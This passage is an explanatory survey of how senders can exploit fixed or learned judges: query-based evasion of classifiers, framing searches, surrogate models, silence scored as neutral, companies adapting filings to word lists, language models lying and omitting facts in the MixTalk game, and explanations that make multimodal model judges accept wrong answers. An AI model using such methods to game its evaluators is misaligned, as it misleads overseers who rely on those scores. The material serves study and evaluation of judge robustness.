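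The method can completely miss errors in updating. The stale model from the earlier example, trained on the honest investigators' reports, convicts whenever the signal is "guilty", so it would answer "convict" whatever scheme the prosecutor described. He would conclude that its threshold was 0.4 and flag 75% of defendants, although he could have had all of them convicted. To discover this, he would have to ask about a test that flags everyone. None of the four types of judge would convict on such a test, so a prosecutor who was sure he faced one of them would never ask about it.

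### Trial messages to a fixed judge

When the receiver is a fixed function f, the sender needs only a message to query it. Suppose the receiver is a judge that accepts claims of any strength from 0 up to an unknown limit between 0 and 1. The sender first tries a claim of strength 0.5, then 0.75 if the judge accepts it or 0.25 if the judge rejects it. Each query halves the interval that contains the limit, so ten queries locate it to within 1/1024. The limit stays the same even if the sender then makes the strongest acceptable claim in every case, whereas a Bayesian receiver's limit would change in response.

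A judge that samples its verdict at random takes longer to measure. Near the limit, it may accept a claim about half the time, and the sender must send the same message about 100 times to estimate that probability with a standard error of 0.05.

With many possible messages, the number of queries the sender needs depends on how much the response to one message reveals about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 wordings, made up of four choices with ten options each. If the judge returns a full score and each option adds a separate amount to it, the sender can find the best wording in 37 queries by scoring one wording and then trying the nine alternatives for each choice, one at a time. But if only one wording has a high score and the scores of the other 9,999 don't help locate it, even the best search method needs about 5,000 queries on average.

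### Near-cheapest evasion

Computer scientists have worked out how many queries a sender needs when he wants to change his message as little as possible. Lowd and Meek posed this problem in 2005. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spammer who can test emails on a dummy account with the same filter as his targets. He starts with the email he would most like to send, which the filter blocks, and another that it accepts. Every change to the first email carries a penalty, for example because it makes the advertisement less effective. He wants an accepted email whose penalty is at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible.

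Lowd and Meek solved this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Their method reconstructs the classifier's boundary. Nelson and colleagues extended the result to classifiers whose blocked or accepted region is convex. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. This family of classifiers includes linear classifiers, as well as detectors that block everything outside a sphere around normal behaviour.

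*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) uses the geometry of a convex blocked region to search for emails that get through. Suppose the cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. With two features, the emails that cost at most C form a diamond around the original. With D features, the shape has 2D corners, each of which changes only one feature. If the filter blocks every corner, convexity means it also blocks everything inside the shape, so no email that costs C or less gets through. If it accepts a corner, the spammer has found an email that gets through at cost C.

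The spammer therefore needs at most 2D queries to check whether a given cost is enough, and he can find the lowest cost by bisection. If there are 100 features and he knows the lowest cost to within a factor of 1,024, getting within 10% of it takes seven rounds of bisection and at most 1,400 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a mixed strategy whose worst-case number of queries grows more slowly as he asks for more precision.

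The problem is harder if the accepted region is the convex one. The diamond may then touch that region between two corners, so an accepted email may exist even if every corner is rejected. Nelson and colleagues use a randomised method instead. The number of queries it needs is still polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the number of bisection rounds.

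Learning the whole boundary of a general convex region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. The spammer avoids this because he needs only one email that works. Many filters may fit all the responses he has seen and still disagree about most emails, but he doesn't need to know which one he faces as long as one email would get through all of them at close to the lowest cost.

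This argument also applies to learned judges, but the limit on queries generally does not, because a neural network's accepted region and its complement may both be non-convex. The theory also assumes that the sender knows the features, can submit any combination of them and always gets the same verdict for the same input. With a judge that reads text, the sender can submit only text, and most combinations of the numbers inside a network don't correspond to any sentence.

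Making the smallest possible change matters only when the sender has something to preserve, such as a link or a particular wrong answer. If he were free to send any message, as the prosecutor is when he writes reports for the stale model, he would send the accepted message he started with. A sender who wants a high score has a different problem, because there is no threshold at which he can stop.

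### What a gradient adds

The toy image classifier from the first section has 10,000 pixels and weights of +0.01 or −0.01. A sender with gradient access gets every weight from one calculation, while a sender who sees only the total needs 10,001 queries, one for the original picture and one for each changed pixel.

A sender who sees only the labels "cat" and "dog" needs only about 14 more queries than one who sees the total. He uses them to bisect between a picture with a total of −0.5 and another with a total of +0.5, until he finds a mixture that the classifier only just labels "dog". He then raises one pixel at a time by 0.01. The label changes to "cat" if the pixel's weight is positive and stays "dog" if it is negative. Testing the pixels takes about 10,000 queries, which he would not need if he could see the gradient.

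These figures depend on the classifier being linear. A neural network's gradient describes only small changes to the current input, so the sender has to recalculate it as he changes the message. He may reach a message that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. A verdict has no useful gradient by itself, since it stays constant almost everywhere and jumps at the threshold. The sender needs the score or probability behind the verdict, or a smooth approximation to it.

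Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive a gradient for a sender who is learning a signalling scheme. In their model, the sender and receiver interact repeatedly and both learn by trial and error. Let π(m | ω) be the sender's scheme, ρ(a | m) the probability that the receiver takes action a after message m, and W(ω, a) the sender's expected payoff from that action in state ω. If we leave out what the receiver observes for herself, their signalling gradient is proportional to

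E[ W(ω, a) · (∇ log π(m | ω) + ∇ log ρ(a | m)) ],

where ∇ means the change with respect to the parameters of the sender's scheme. The first term makes messages more likely if they tend to lead to actions the sender wants. The second describes how the receiver's action probabilities change when the sender's parameters change the message. To calculate it, the sender has to work backwards through the receiver's own network.

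Suppose the sender's parameter is the strength m of a claim and the judge accepts it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(4m − 2))). At m = 0.5 the probability is 0.5 and its slope is 1, so a linear estimate from the gradient gives a probability of 0.6 at m = 0.6. The exact value is 0.599. A sender without gradient access would have to estimate the slope from many accepted and rejected claims.

Lin and colleagues argue that the gradient is biased without the receiver's term. For a fixed receiver, this is true when the sender's parameters change the message itself, as in the example of the claim. If he instead chooses from a fixed list of messages, his parameters change only how often he sends each one, and the first term alone gives the correct gradient.

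Lin and colleagues' first experiment shows why gradients are not enough against a receiver that learns. A professor recommends students to an employer. One third of the students are strong, and the employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. The professor wants every student hired. When he followed the gradient of his own payoff, with or without the receiver's term, the employer learned to ignore him. When Lin and colleagues added a constraint that the employer must gain from following the messages, the professor reached the equilibrium that is best for him. In a harder game, where the sender guided a receiver around a grid over many steps, the receiver's term was important as well as the constraint.

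A frozen employer would not learn to ignore the professor, so he would have no need of the constraint.

### Searching over wording

A sender can also choose how to describe the situation before he presents any evidence. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) calls this description a framing. The sender chooses it before he learns the state, so it carries no information about the state. It still gives the receiver a prior, which need not be correct, and she updates that prior by Bayes's rule when she receives the sender's messages. The paper's model therefore needs a framing-to-belief map, which gives the prior that each framing produces.

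Suppose the judge adopts a prior of μ because of the framing, while the true share of guilty defendants is still 0.3. If the test flags every guilty defendant and a share q of the innocent, she convicts a flagged defendant as long as μ is at least (1 − μ)q. For μ up to 0.5, the prosecutor can therefore set q to μ / (1 − μ), and the conviction rate is

0.3 + 0.7 × μ / (1 − μ).

At μ = 0.3 the judge convicts the usual 60% of defendants, and at μ = 0.4 she convicts 76.7%. In the second case she believes that half of the defendants she convicts are guilty, but the true share is 0.3 / 0.767, or 39%. The framing causes this entire calibration gap of 0.11, because she interprets the test itself correctly.

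Small changes in belief can have large effects if the test is already fixed. Dütting and colleagues illustrate this with a courtroom where the probability of guilt is 0.33 and the test flags all guilty defendants and half of the innocent. (Their text swaps "guilty" and "innocent", but their figures fit this version.) With the correct prior, the judge's posterior after a flag is just under 0.5, so she convicts nobody. If the framing raises her prior to 1/3, she convicts everyone the test flags, about two thirds of defendants. They prove that jumps like this are typical when at least one message is possible in every state. They also prove that finding the best prior to induce for a fixed scheme is NP-hard, even if the sender can induce any prior.

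The sender has an easier problem when he can choose the scheme as well, because his best payoff then changes continuously with the prior, as long as the prior rules out no state. He still needs a margin for error. If the prosecutor designs his test for μ = 0.4 but the framing produces only 0.39, the judge's posterior after a flag is 0.49 and she convicts nobody. A test designed for 0.39 would have got him 74.8% convictions instead of the 76.7% he hoped for. Dütting and colleagues show more generally that such a margin keeps the sender's loss at most proportional to the error in the framing-to-belief map.

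To estimate such a map, they asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 what style-conscious customers would believe about a clothing line after reading a real brand's slogan and description. The line could be chic or functional, and either durable or not, which gave four combinations. They also asked 55 people to judge, from the target customer's point of view, which of two combinations was more likely, and converted these comparisons into probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the human ones. Claude's differed more but ranked the four combinations in the same order. The brand's expected payoff was similar under all three sets of beliefs.

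This test used a single framing, so it doesn't show whether the language models can predict how beliefs change from one framing to another, which a search relies on. Dütting and colleagues had language models rewrite the slogan repeatedly and scored each version using GPT-5.2's estimates of the resulting beliefs and a separate accuracy rating. Scores rose above the original slogan's, and Claude, which made bolder changes, did better than GPT-5.2. These improvements show that the search can influence the scoring model, but only a new test on people could show whether customers respond the same way.

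When the receiver is a language model, the sender can query it directly instead of using a stand-in. Searching over framings then means searching over one more part of the input to f. But the Bayesian second stage may not apply, because the receiver may not combine the induced prior with the evidence correctly.

### Surrogate receivers

A sender who can't query the receiver often enough can train a surrogate, a model that predicts the receiver's responses. He then uses the surrogate to search for messages and sends the real receiver only the ones he finds.

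Yu, Tang and colleagues did this for human receivers in *Encoding Human Behavior in Information Design through Deep Learning*. They first asked 100 online workers to make 20 decisions each about whether to buy a product of unknown quality, given the result of a noisy inspection and its error rates. A neural network trained on most of these decisions correctly predicted 77.0% of the rest, compared with 56.2% for the Bayesian model and 73.5% for Tang and Ho's earlier model of distorted beliefs and noisy choices.

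The network takes the sender's scheme as an input, along with the message, the prior and the buyer's payoffs, so it can represent buyers who trust an inspection less when its error rate is higher. A surrogate given only the message would model these buyers as a fixed receiver, whose response to a message doesn't change with the scheme. A sender who relied on that surrogate might choose a scheme the buyers would reject.

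Yu and colleagues then trained a second network, HAIDNet, to choose schemes that maximize the sender's payoff against the surrogate. Its training follows gradients through the surrogate, so it doesn't require the gradient of a real person's choices. To test HAIDNet, they divided 200 new workers among four kinds of scheme. HAIDNet's schemes gave the sender the highest payoff on average, significantly more than the schemes designed for a Bayesian did. They also gave the buyers the lowest average payoff of the four groups, 0.532. The surrogate had therefore captured tendencies that the new workers shared, and the sender profited from them at the buyers' expense.

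In 2020, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan similarly trained an adversary on a model of human choices, then tested it on people.

A surrogate can mislead the sender if it differs from the real receiver. In simulations with noisy receivers, Yu and colleagues designed schemes for one noise level and tested them at others. At the next higher or lower level they tested, the schemes earned at least 92% of the best payoff any tested scheme achieved. Across all mismatches, the lowest figure was 69%.

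Accuracy on ordinary inputs also overstates how well the surrogate will work in a search, because the search favours messages that the surrogate overrates. Suppose the true scores of 1,000 messages vary with a standard deviation of 1 around an average of 0, and the surrogate's predictions have independent errors of the same size. If both follow a normal distribution, the message with the highest prediction has a predicted score of about 4.6 but a true score of only about 2.3. In general, the share of the predicted gain that transfers to the real receiver is

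V / (V + σ²),

where V is the variance of the true scores and σ² that of the errors. Errors that the surrogate shares with the real receiver don't reduce this share. If both overrate confident wording, a message that exploits the surrogate will exploit the receiver too.

Meanings that a sender and receiver develop together may not transfer to other partners. When Lin and colleagues repeated the professor experiment from different random starting points, some professors learned to send 1 for strong students and others learned to send 0. Each employer understood the professor it had trained with, but if paired with a professor from the other group, it would hire the students that professor meant to reject. A surrogate trained from scratch with the sender may have the same problem, whereas one trained on the real receiver's responses will learn the receiver's conventions.

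A few queries to the real receiver can correct many of the surrogate's errors. In the example with 1,000 messages, suppose the sender tests the ten with the highest predicted scores on the real judge and sends the best. He can then expect a true score of about 3.0, compared with 3.2 for the best of all 1,000. If he tested ten messages at random, he could expect only about 1.5. A developer who limits queries to restrict what a sender can find therefore also has to consider what the sender can learn from other models.

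## Disclosing evidence to a receiver that does not infer from silence

When the receiver can check whatever a sender submits, the sender can't make false claims but can still leave evidence out. Economists call these situations evidence games. How much the sender gains from withholding evidence depends on how the receiver responds to silence.

### Unraveling

Suppose the quality x of a seller's product is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller knows x and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing. He wants the buyer's estimate of x to be as high as possible. Her estimate is x if he proves it and some number s if he says nothing.

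If a buyer estimates a silent seller's quality at s, sellers with quality above s disclose it, because proof gets them a higher estimate than silence does. Sellers below s stay silent. Their average quality is s/2, so a buyer who knows this has to lower her estimate to s/2. If she starts at 0.5, she lowers it to 0.25, sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 then disclose, and she lowers it again to 0.125, and so on. The only estimate that fits the sellers' behaviour is 0, so every seller with quality above 0 discloses.

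This process is called unraveling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces the idea to work by Viscusi in 1978 and by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. The sellers disclose voluntarily because the buyer assumes the worst about those who don't, just as the judge in the courtroom example took the prosecutor's silence as a sign of innocence.

### A fixed score for silence

We now replace the buyer with a learned judge that scores silence at 0.5 whatever the sellers do. A model could easily learn this score if evidence was missing from its training data for reasons unrelated to quality. The products without evidence would then have had an average quality of 0.5, and a model trained to minimise squared error would learn to output that average.

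Every seller below 0.5 now stays silent. Their average quality is 0.25, so the judge overrates them by 0.25 on average. The other half prove their quality, so the judge makes no error about them. Its average estimate across all sellers is 0.625, although their average quality is 0.5.

If the judge gives silence a fixed score s between 0 and 1, a share s of sellers stay silent, and the judge overrates them by s/2 on average. A seller with query access can find s by submitting nothing and looking at the score. He doesn't have to search over wordings or say anything false.

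When the judge only passes or fails products, a small change in s can have a large effect. Suppose it passes anything with a score of at least 0.5. If silence scores 0.5, every product passes, including the half that should fail. If silence scores 0.49, only sellers who can prove a quality of 0.5 or more get a pass, and the judge makes no errors.

In the unraveling argument, the buyer lowers her estimate of silent sellers each time sellers respond to it. A frozen judge does not lower its score for silence in this way, but its developers could lower that score by repeatedly retraining the judge on silent cases.

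### Why silence can persist with rational receivers

Some sellers may stay silent even when the buyer is fully rational, so a seller's silence doesn't prove that the buyer is naive. In the early 1980s, Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia explained such silence by the cost of disclosure. A company may have to pay for verification, or its competitors may learn something useful.

Suppose disclosure costs 0.1 in the example. A seller then discloses only if x is at least s + 0.1, so the average quality of silent sellers is (s + 0.1)/2. This equals s when s is 0.1. Sellers with quality below 0.2 then stay silent, and the buyer correctly estimates their average quality to be 0.1.

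Ronald Dye, followed by Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon, gave another explanation later in the decade. The buyer may not know whether the seller has any evidence, and a seller who has none can't prove it. Suppose a quarter of sellers at every quality level have no evidence. A rational buyer then estimates a silent seller's quality at 1/3. Sellers who have evidence of a quality below 1/3 withhold it, and they make up another quarter of all sellers. Half the silent sellers therefore have no evidence and average 1/2, while the other half are withholding evidence and average 1/6. The average across both halves is 1/3, so the buyer's estimate is again correct.

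The judge that scores silence at 0.5 would still be wrong in this market. More sellers would withhold evidence, and the average quality of the silent ones would be 0.35, so the judge would overrate them by 0.15 on average. A score of 0.5 would be correct only if no seller had evidence to withhold. A score of 0 would make every seller with evidence disclose it, but it would be unfair to the quarter of sellers who have none, whose average quality is 0.5.

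Bertomeu and colleagues show that both explanations are special cases of a model in which the cost of disclosure is random and only the sender knows it. If the cost is always the same, the model reduces to that of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If the cost is either zero or infinite, it reduces to Dye's, because a sender without evidence behaves like one whose cost is infinite.

They also show that a cost does not always stop unraveling. A seller who discloses avoids being grouped with everyone worse than him, so he gains the difference between his quality and their average. In the example, a seller of quality x gains x/2, so with a cost of 0.1, sellers with quality below 0.2 stay silent. But if extremely bad outcomes are common enough, the gain may exceed the cost for every seller, and then they all disclose.

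Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to the earnings forecasts that company managers publish. They estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. Managers also disclosed a good deal of bad news, which would not happen in the classical models without random costs.

To tell whether a receiver is naive, an auditor has to find out the true quality of the silent senders and compare its average with the receiver's estimate. The share of senders who stay silent is weak evidence either way.

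Laboratory experiments allow this comparison because the experimenter knows the true quality. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. In an earlier version of the study, Jin and colleagues reported that receivers drew better conclusions when they saw how often senders disclosed at each level of quality. A frozen judge could use this information about the senders' scheme only if it appeared in the input.

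### Company filings and the 2011 word list

A program that scores a document by counting words from a list of negative words also treats silence as neutral. It gives the same score to a company with no problems, a company that leaves its problems out, and a company that describes them in words not on the list. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) provides the main field evidence on how senders respond to such a rule. It studies the annual and quarterly reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

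Cao and colleagues first needed to measure how many of a company's readers were machines, and they used the SEC website's log of who downloaded each filing. In the 2022 draft of the article, they count a visitor as a machine on any day when its internet address downloads filings from more than 50 companies, and they add visitors that the log identifies as web crawlers. They predict machine readership for a new filing using only information from before it appeared. Their measure is the logarithm of the average number of machine downloads of the company's filings over the previous four quarters, counting only the first seven days after each filing appeared.

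Machine downloads of company filings rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads. Five of the ten investors with the most machine downloads were well-known quantitative hedge funds, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. Trading began sooner after a filing appeared if more machines were expected to read it.

Companies with more machine readers produced filings that were easier for programs to process, for example with tables that were easier to separate from the text. Within the same company, controlling for changes common to all companies in a year, a one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24-standard-deviation increase in machine readability. Other downloads had no meaningful relationship with machine readability. Cao and colleagues consider this kind of adaptation harmless or even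 welcome because it makes the same information easier to extract.

Cao and colleagues' evidence about tone relies on the publication of a new scoring rule. In 2011, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published lists of words that are negative in a financial context, and these became a leading resource for programs that rate the tone of company documents. Before then, researchers and practitioners had mostly used a general psychological dictionary from Harvard, which human readers had known for many years, as Cao and colleagues note in a summary of the study. If companies were adapting to the new rule, only the negative words on the new list should have become rarer, whereas a general shift to a more cheerful tone should have made the Harvard dictionary's negative words rarer too.

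The results fit the second explanation. Companies that expected many machine downloads avoided the new list's negative words, but only after 2011, and their use of the Harvard words did not change in the same way. Cao and colleagues also compared the third of companies with the most machine downloads to the third with the fewest. Up to 2010, the difference between the two word counts followed the same trend in both groups. Afterwards, the group with the most downloads cut its use of the new list's words relative to the Harvard words and relative to the other group. These companies also began avoiding words on Loughran and McDonald's other lists, which cover litigation, uncertainty, and weak and strong expressions of confidence.

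An average filing contains 1.63 of the list's negative words per 100 words, and a quarter of filings contain fewer than 1.19. A company with an average report of 10,000 words could therefore move into the most positive quarter by replacing about 45 of its 163 negative words, without changing any facts.

Companies that would soon need outside financing also avoided the words more, and those at greater risk of lawsuits did so less. Cao and colleagues explain that investors would soon learn to ignore tone if every company could improve it without any drawback. Claims likewise remain informative in Kartik's model of lying costs because exaggerating hurts the sender.

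They found a similar change after Google released BERT in 2018. BERT is a language model that reads words in context, so a company cannot lower its score just by avoiding the words on a list. But negative sentiment, as measured by a financial version of BERT, fell more after 2018 among companies with more technologically advanced investors. Managers of companies with more machine readers also sounded more positive and excited on conference calls, as measured by audio software. Some investor relations departments reportedly run draft documents through text-analysis software before publishing them, which gives them something close to query access.

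It is harder to show that machine readers caused these changes. A machine has to download a filing to read it, but a download doesn't prove that a machine read the filing. Some hidden factor could also affect both which companies investors follow and how those companies write. Cao and colleagues therefore used two other measures. One was the share of a company's stock held by investors that had advertised jobs in AI. The other was the share of working-age people with information technology degrees in the states where its investors had their headquarters. Most investors chose their headquarters before the AI era, so a company's writing is unlikely to have influenced the second measure. But investors in states with more of these graduates may prefer companies that were changing for other reasons.

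Human analysts could also have read the 2011 lists, and companies with many machine readers may have more of these analysts too. The comparison with the Harvard dictionary can't fully separate the two audiences because it compares two lists rather than two kinds of reader. A fall in negative words doesn't show whether companies softened the same bad news or left it out, and the changes in wording don't show whether the algorithms were misled. An investor could have noticed the new style and adjusted for it, so the study is much stronger evidence about senders than about harm to receivers.

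### Language models that make and check claims

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested language models as both senders and receivers. In its game, MixTalk, the sender knows 12 or 24 facts about something such as a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. Each fact is a number from 0 to 4. The sender chooses which facts to make claims about, pays for each claim, and adds a short statement. The receiver can then pay to check a few of the claims, but only half of the facts are checkable. Finally, it estimates the value of every fact.

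The sender gains from a correct estimate by the receiver on some facts and from a high estimate on others. If a fully reliable check contradicts a claim, the sender loses its whole reward for that round and still bears the costs it has already incurred. Both players know all of this, so the receiver knows which estimates the sender would like to inflate.

Five models played every role against one another, with 90 rounds for each pairing. Kimi K2 Thinking often made false claims about facts, whether or not the receiver could check them. This worked well with 12 facts but less well with 24, where receivers caught it more often. Grok 4.1 Fast also lied, but receivers caught it far less often. Both models left out little in the smaller games but about half of the facts, weighted by importance, in the larger ones. GPT-4.1-mini never lied and averaged 0.46 as a sender, compared with 0.52 for Grok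 and Kimi.

Gemini 3 Flash left out the most, about three quarters of the facts weighted by importance in the larger games, and earned the least as a sender, 0.45. A sender can lose by leaving out facts that would have helped it, so this result does not show that the receivers were good at inferring from silence. In the example of the sellers, silence helps only those whose quality is below s, and a seller with a quality of 0.9 who says nothing gives up 0.4.

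The receivers distrusted many claims. The table gives their results in the games with 12 facts. "Distrust" is the total importance of the claims that the receiver did not accept, and "mistaken distrust" is the total for only those that were true.

| Receiver | Distrust | Mistaken distrust | Accuracy | Cost of checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
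| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

Each payoff is the accuracy minus the cost of checks, apart from rounding. All five receivers were about equally accurate, so their ranking mostly reflects how much they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini finished last because it checked far too much. Mahmud and colleagues also gave Grok advice, drawn from the best receivers' play, on how often to check each fact and how much to spend. In the larger games, its checking costs fell by 18.7% and its payoff rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy.

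Across all five models, average payoffs as sender and as receiver are slightly positively correlated, although Mahmud and colleagues conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. Kimi and Gemini were good senders and poor receivers, but GPT-4.1-mini was weak in both roles.

The receivers discounted claims much more than they marked down omitted facts. Mahmud and colleagues measured pessimism by how far a receiver's estimates of omitted facts fell below the facts' prior averages, weighted by importance. Pessimism was between 0.03 and 0.10 in the smaller games. In the larger games, where senders left out much more, it was between −0.02 and 0 for Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini. These three receivers estimated omitted facts at roughly the prior average, like the judge that scored silence at 0.5.

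That may not have been a mistake in every case. Claims cost money, so a sender might leave out a fact for reasons unrelated to its value. A sender that gains from an accurate estimate also has no reason to hide a low value. Estimates that are too high for some facts can cancel out estimates that are too low for others. Establishing naivety would require comparing the receivers' estimates with the true averages of the omitted facts.

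Mahmud and colleagues reran the game with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver to see what verification changes. In a cheap-talk version, Grok could make any claim without penalty, and the receiver could check none of them. Grok lied much more, and the receiver was least accurate. In a disclosure version, the receiver automatically saw the true value of every fact that Grok chose to reveal. Grok mostly stopped lying and revealed only favourable facts, and the receiver was most accurate.

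GPT-5-mini was more pessimistic about omitted facts when claims were harder to verify. Unraveling theory suggests the reverse, since silence is most revealing when the sender could easily have proved a good value. The receiver was therefore least suspicious of omissions in the version where omitting facts was the sender's main way to mislead it. But this result comes from a single pair of models, and the cheap-talk version removed the cost of claims as well as the checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification.

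### Treating selected evidence as a random sample

A receiver can interpret silence correctly and still misread the evidence the sender discloses. Suppose a forensic test comes back positive for 60% of guilty defendants and 40% of innocent ones, and repeated tests are independent. The judge's prior probability of guilt is 0.3, she convicts when that probability reaches 0.5, and court rules limit the prosecutor to three results.

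Suppose the prosecutor runs exactly three tests and all are positive. Each result multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.5, so the judge correctly raises her estimate to 0.59 and convicts. Two positive results would raise it only to 0.49. Now suppose he runs ten tests and shows three positive ones whenever he has at least three. He will have them for 99% of guilty defendants and 83% of innocent ones, so the true frequency of guilt when he shows three positive results is only 0.34. If the judge treats the three results as a random sample, she still estimates 0.59.

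| Tests the prosecutor runs | Judge's estimate after three positives | True frequency of guilt | Convictions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 43 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 88 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 99.7 |

With ten tests, the prosecutor gets far more than the 60% of convictions he could get from a Bayesian judge, although every result he shows is genuine. Treating silence more strictly would not help the judge. Even if she acquitted every defendant with an empty file, she would still convict 88% of defendants, because the prosecutor submits three positive results in those cases. In the seller example, by contrast, the judge interprets disclosed evidence perfectly and makes errors only about silence.

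To correct for selection, the judge needs to know how many results the prosecutor could choose from. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) studies the case where the receiver does not know how much evidence the sender has. It points out that the best-known models of this case, by Shin and Dziuda, are poorly suited to studying how selective senders are, because their evidence has only two possible values. In its own model, agents pass evidence on to their successors, so the evidence a sender can choose from depends on what earlier senders disclosed.

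This error can also occur in MixTalk, because some of its facts are correlated. A receiver that sees a high value for one fact may raise its estimate of a related fact that the sender withheld, without considering that the sender chose which to reveal. The measure of pessimism would then combine both errors, since the receiver might lower its estimate because of the silence and raise it because of the correlation.

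A learned judge faces the same difficulty when a model picks the best of many attempted justifications, or mentions only the considerations that support its answer. A tester can check for each error separately. To test for selection, they can show the judge the same three results and change only the stated number of tests the sender ran. The judge's estimate should fall from 0.59 to 0.34 as that number rises from three to ten. To test how the judge treats silence, they can remove an unfavourable result from a submission but keep a statement that the sender has that result. If the score rises, the judge is rewarding the sender for withholding evidence.

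## Measuring how far a sender can move a learned judge

How far a sender can move a learned judge depends on how much effort goes into choosing the message. The sender can write one ordinary justification and submit it untested, or train a model on the judge's scores for hundreds of thousands of attempts. Researchers have measured the effects of both approaches in separate experiments.

### Explanations written without a search

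Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how far a sender can move a judge without any search. Their benchmark, JUPE, tests 14 multimodal language models as judges. Each judge sees an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, but no reference answer. It chooses one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two "incorrect" verdicts count as rejecting the answer and the other two as accepting it.

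Cai and colleagues kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation that came with the answer. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini proposed the answers, 84 right and 96 wrong. It also wrote three kinds of supporting explanation: a plain justification, the reasoning trace it produced along with the answer, and an argument rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques. The two controls were text that sounded like an explanation but mentioned nothing specific, and a reasoning trace borrowed from a different question.

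| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty text (control) | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Trace from another question (control) | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Deliberate persuasion lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 percentage points, no more than plain justifications (12.7) or reasoning traces (13.8) did. Three language models rated how much rhetoric each persuasion technique added, and their ratings did not correlate with the technique's effect. Threats, rated highest, and dense information, rated lowest, worked about equally well.

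Even some confident verdicts changed. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" with no explanation attached, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with empty text.

Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from accepting wrong answers. Cai and colleagues added 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly on their own. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when given no explanations and 77% when given persuasive ones.

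### A lower bar for acceptance

The judges rejected fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so they may have become more lenient without becoming worse at telling the two apart. Signal detection theory separates these effects. It assumes that the judge gives each answer an internal score for correctness and accepts the answer if the score is above a cut-off. The scores are assumed to follow normal distributions with the same spread for right and wrong answers, but a higher average for right ones.

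Let W be the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and R the share of right answers it rejects. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share p below it. Then

d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)].

The discriminability d′ is the distance between the two average impressions, in standard deviations. The criterion c is the judge's cut-off, measured from the midpoint between those averages. A lower c means the judge accepts more readily.

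Gemma 3 12B, one of the open models, rejected 45 of the 96 wrong answers and 24 of the 84 right ones when they came without justifications, which gives d′ = 0.49 and c = −0.32. With plain justifications, it rejected 21 wrong answers and 9 right ones, which gives d′ = 0.47 and c = −1.01. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) hardly changed, but its cut-off (c) fell by 0.69.

The other judges mostly followed this pattern. The average criterion fell by 0.39 with plain justifications, 0.45 with reasoning traces and 0.39 with deliberate persuasion, and 12 of the 14 judges had a lower criterion. Average discriminability rose by 0.04 to 0.09, within sampling error of zero. The 95% interval for plain justifications is wide, from −0.16 to 0.26, so the explanations may have helped or hurt discrimination somewhat.

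Overall accuracy shows little of the change. It fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges gained on right answers most of what they lost on wrong ones. The published averages imply that accuracy even rose, to about 61%, when the explanation came from a different question. The judges had been too lenient, so a confusing explanation raised their accuracy by making them reject more answers, both right and wrong.

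The judges' acceptance rate is more revealing. They accepted about 66% of the answers when shown no explanation and 78% when shown a plain justification, although only 47% were right. A developer who used this rate to estimate the answering model's accuracy would overestimate it by about 20 points without explanations and 32 with plain justifications.

### Controls and exceptions

The controls suggest that the judges responded to the content of the explanations. Empty text made them slightly stricter, raising c by 0.08 on average, so the presence of an explanation alone cannot account for the leniency. An explanation from another question raised c by 0.95 on average and made every judge stricter.

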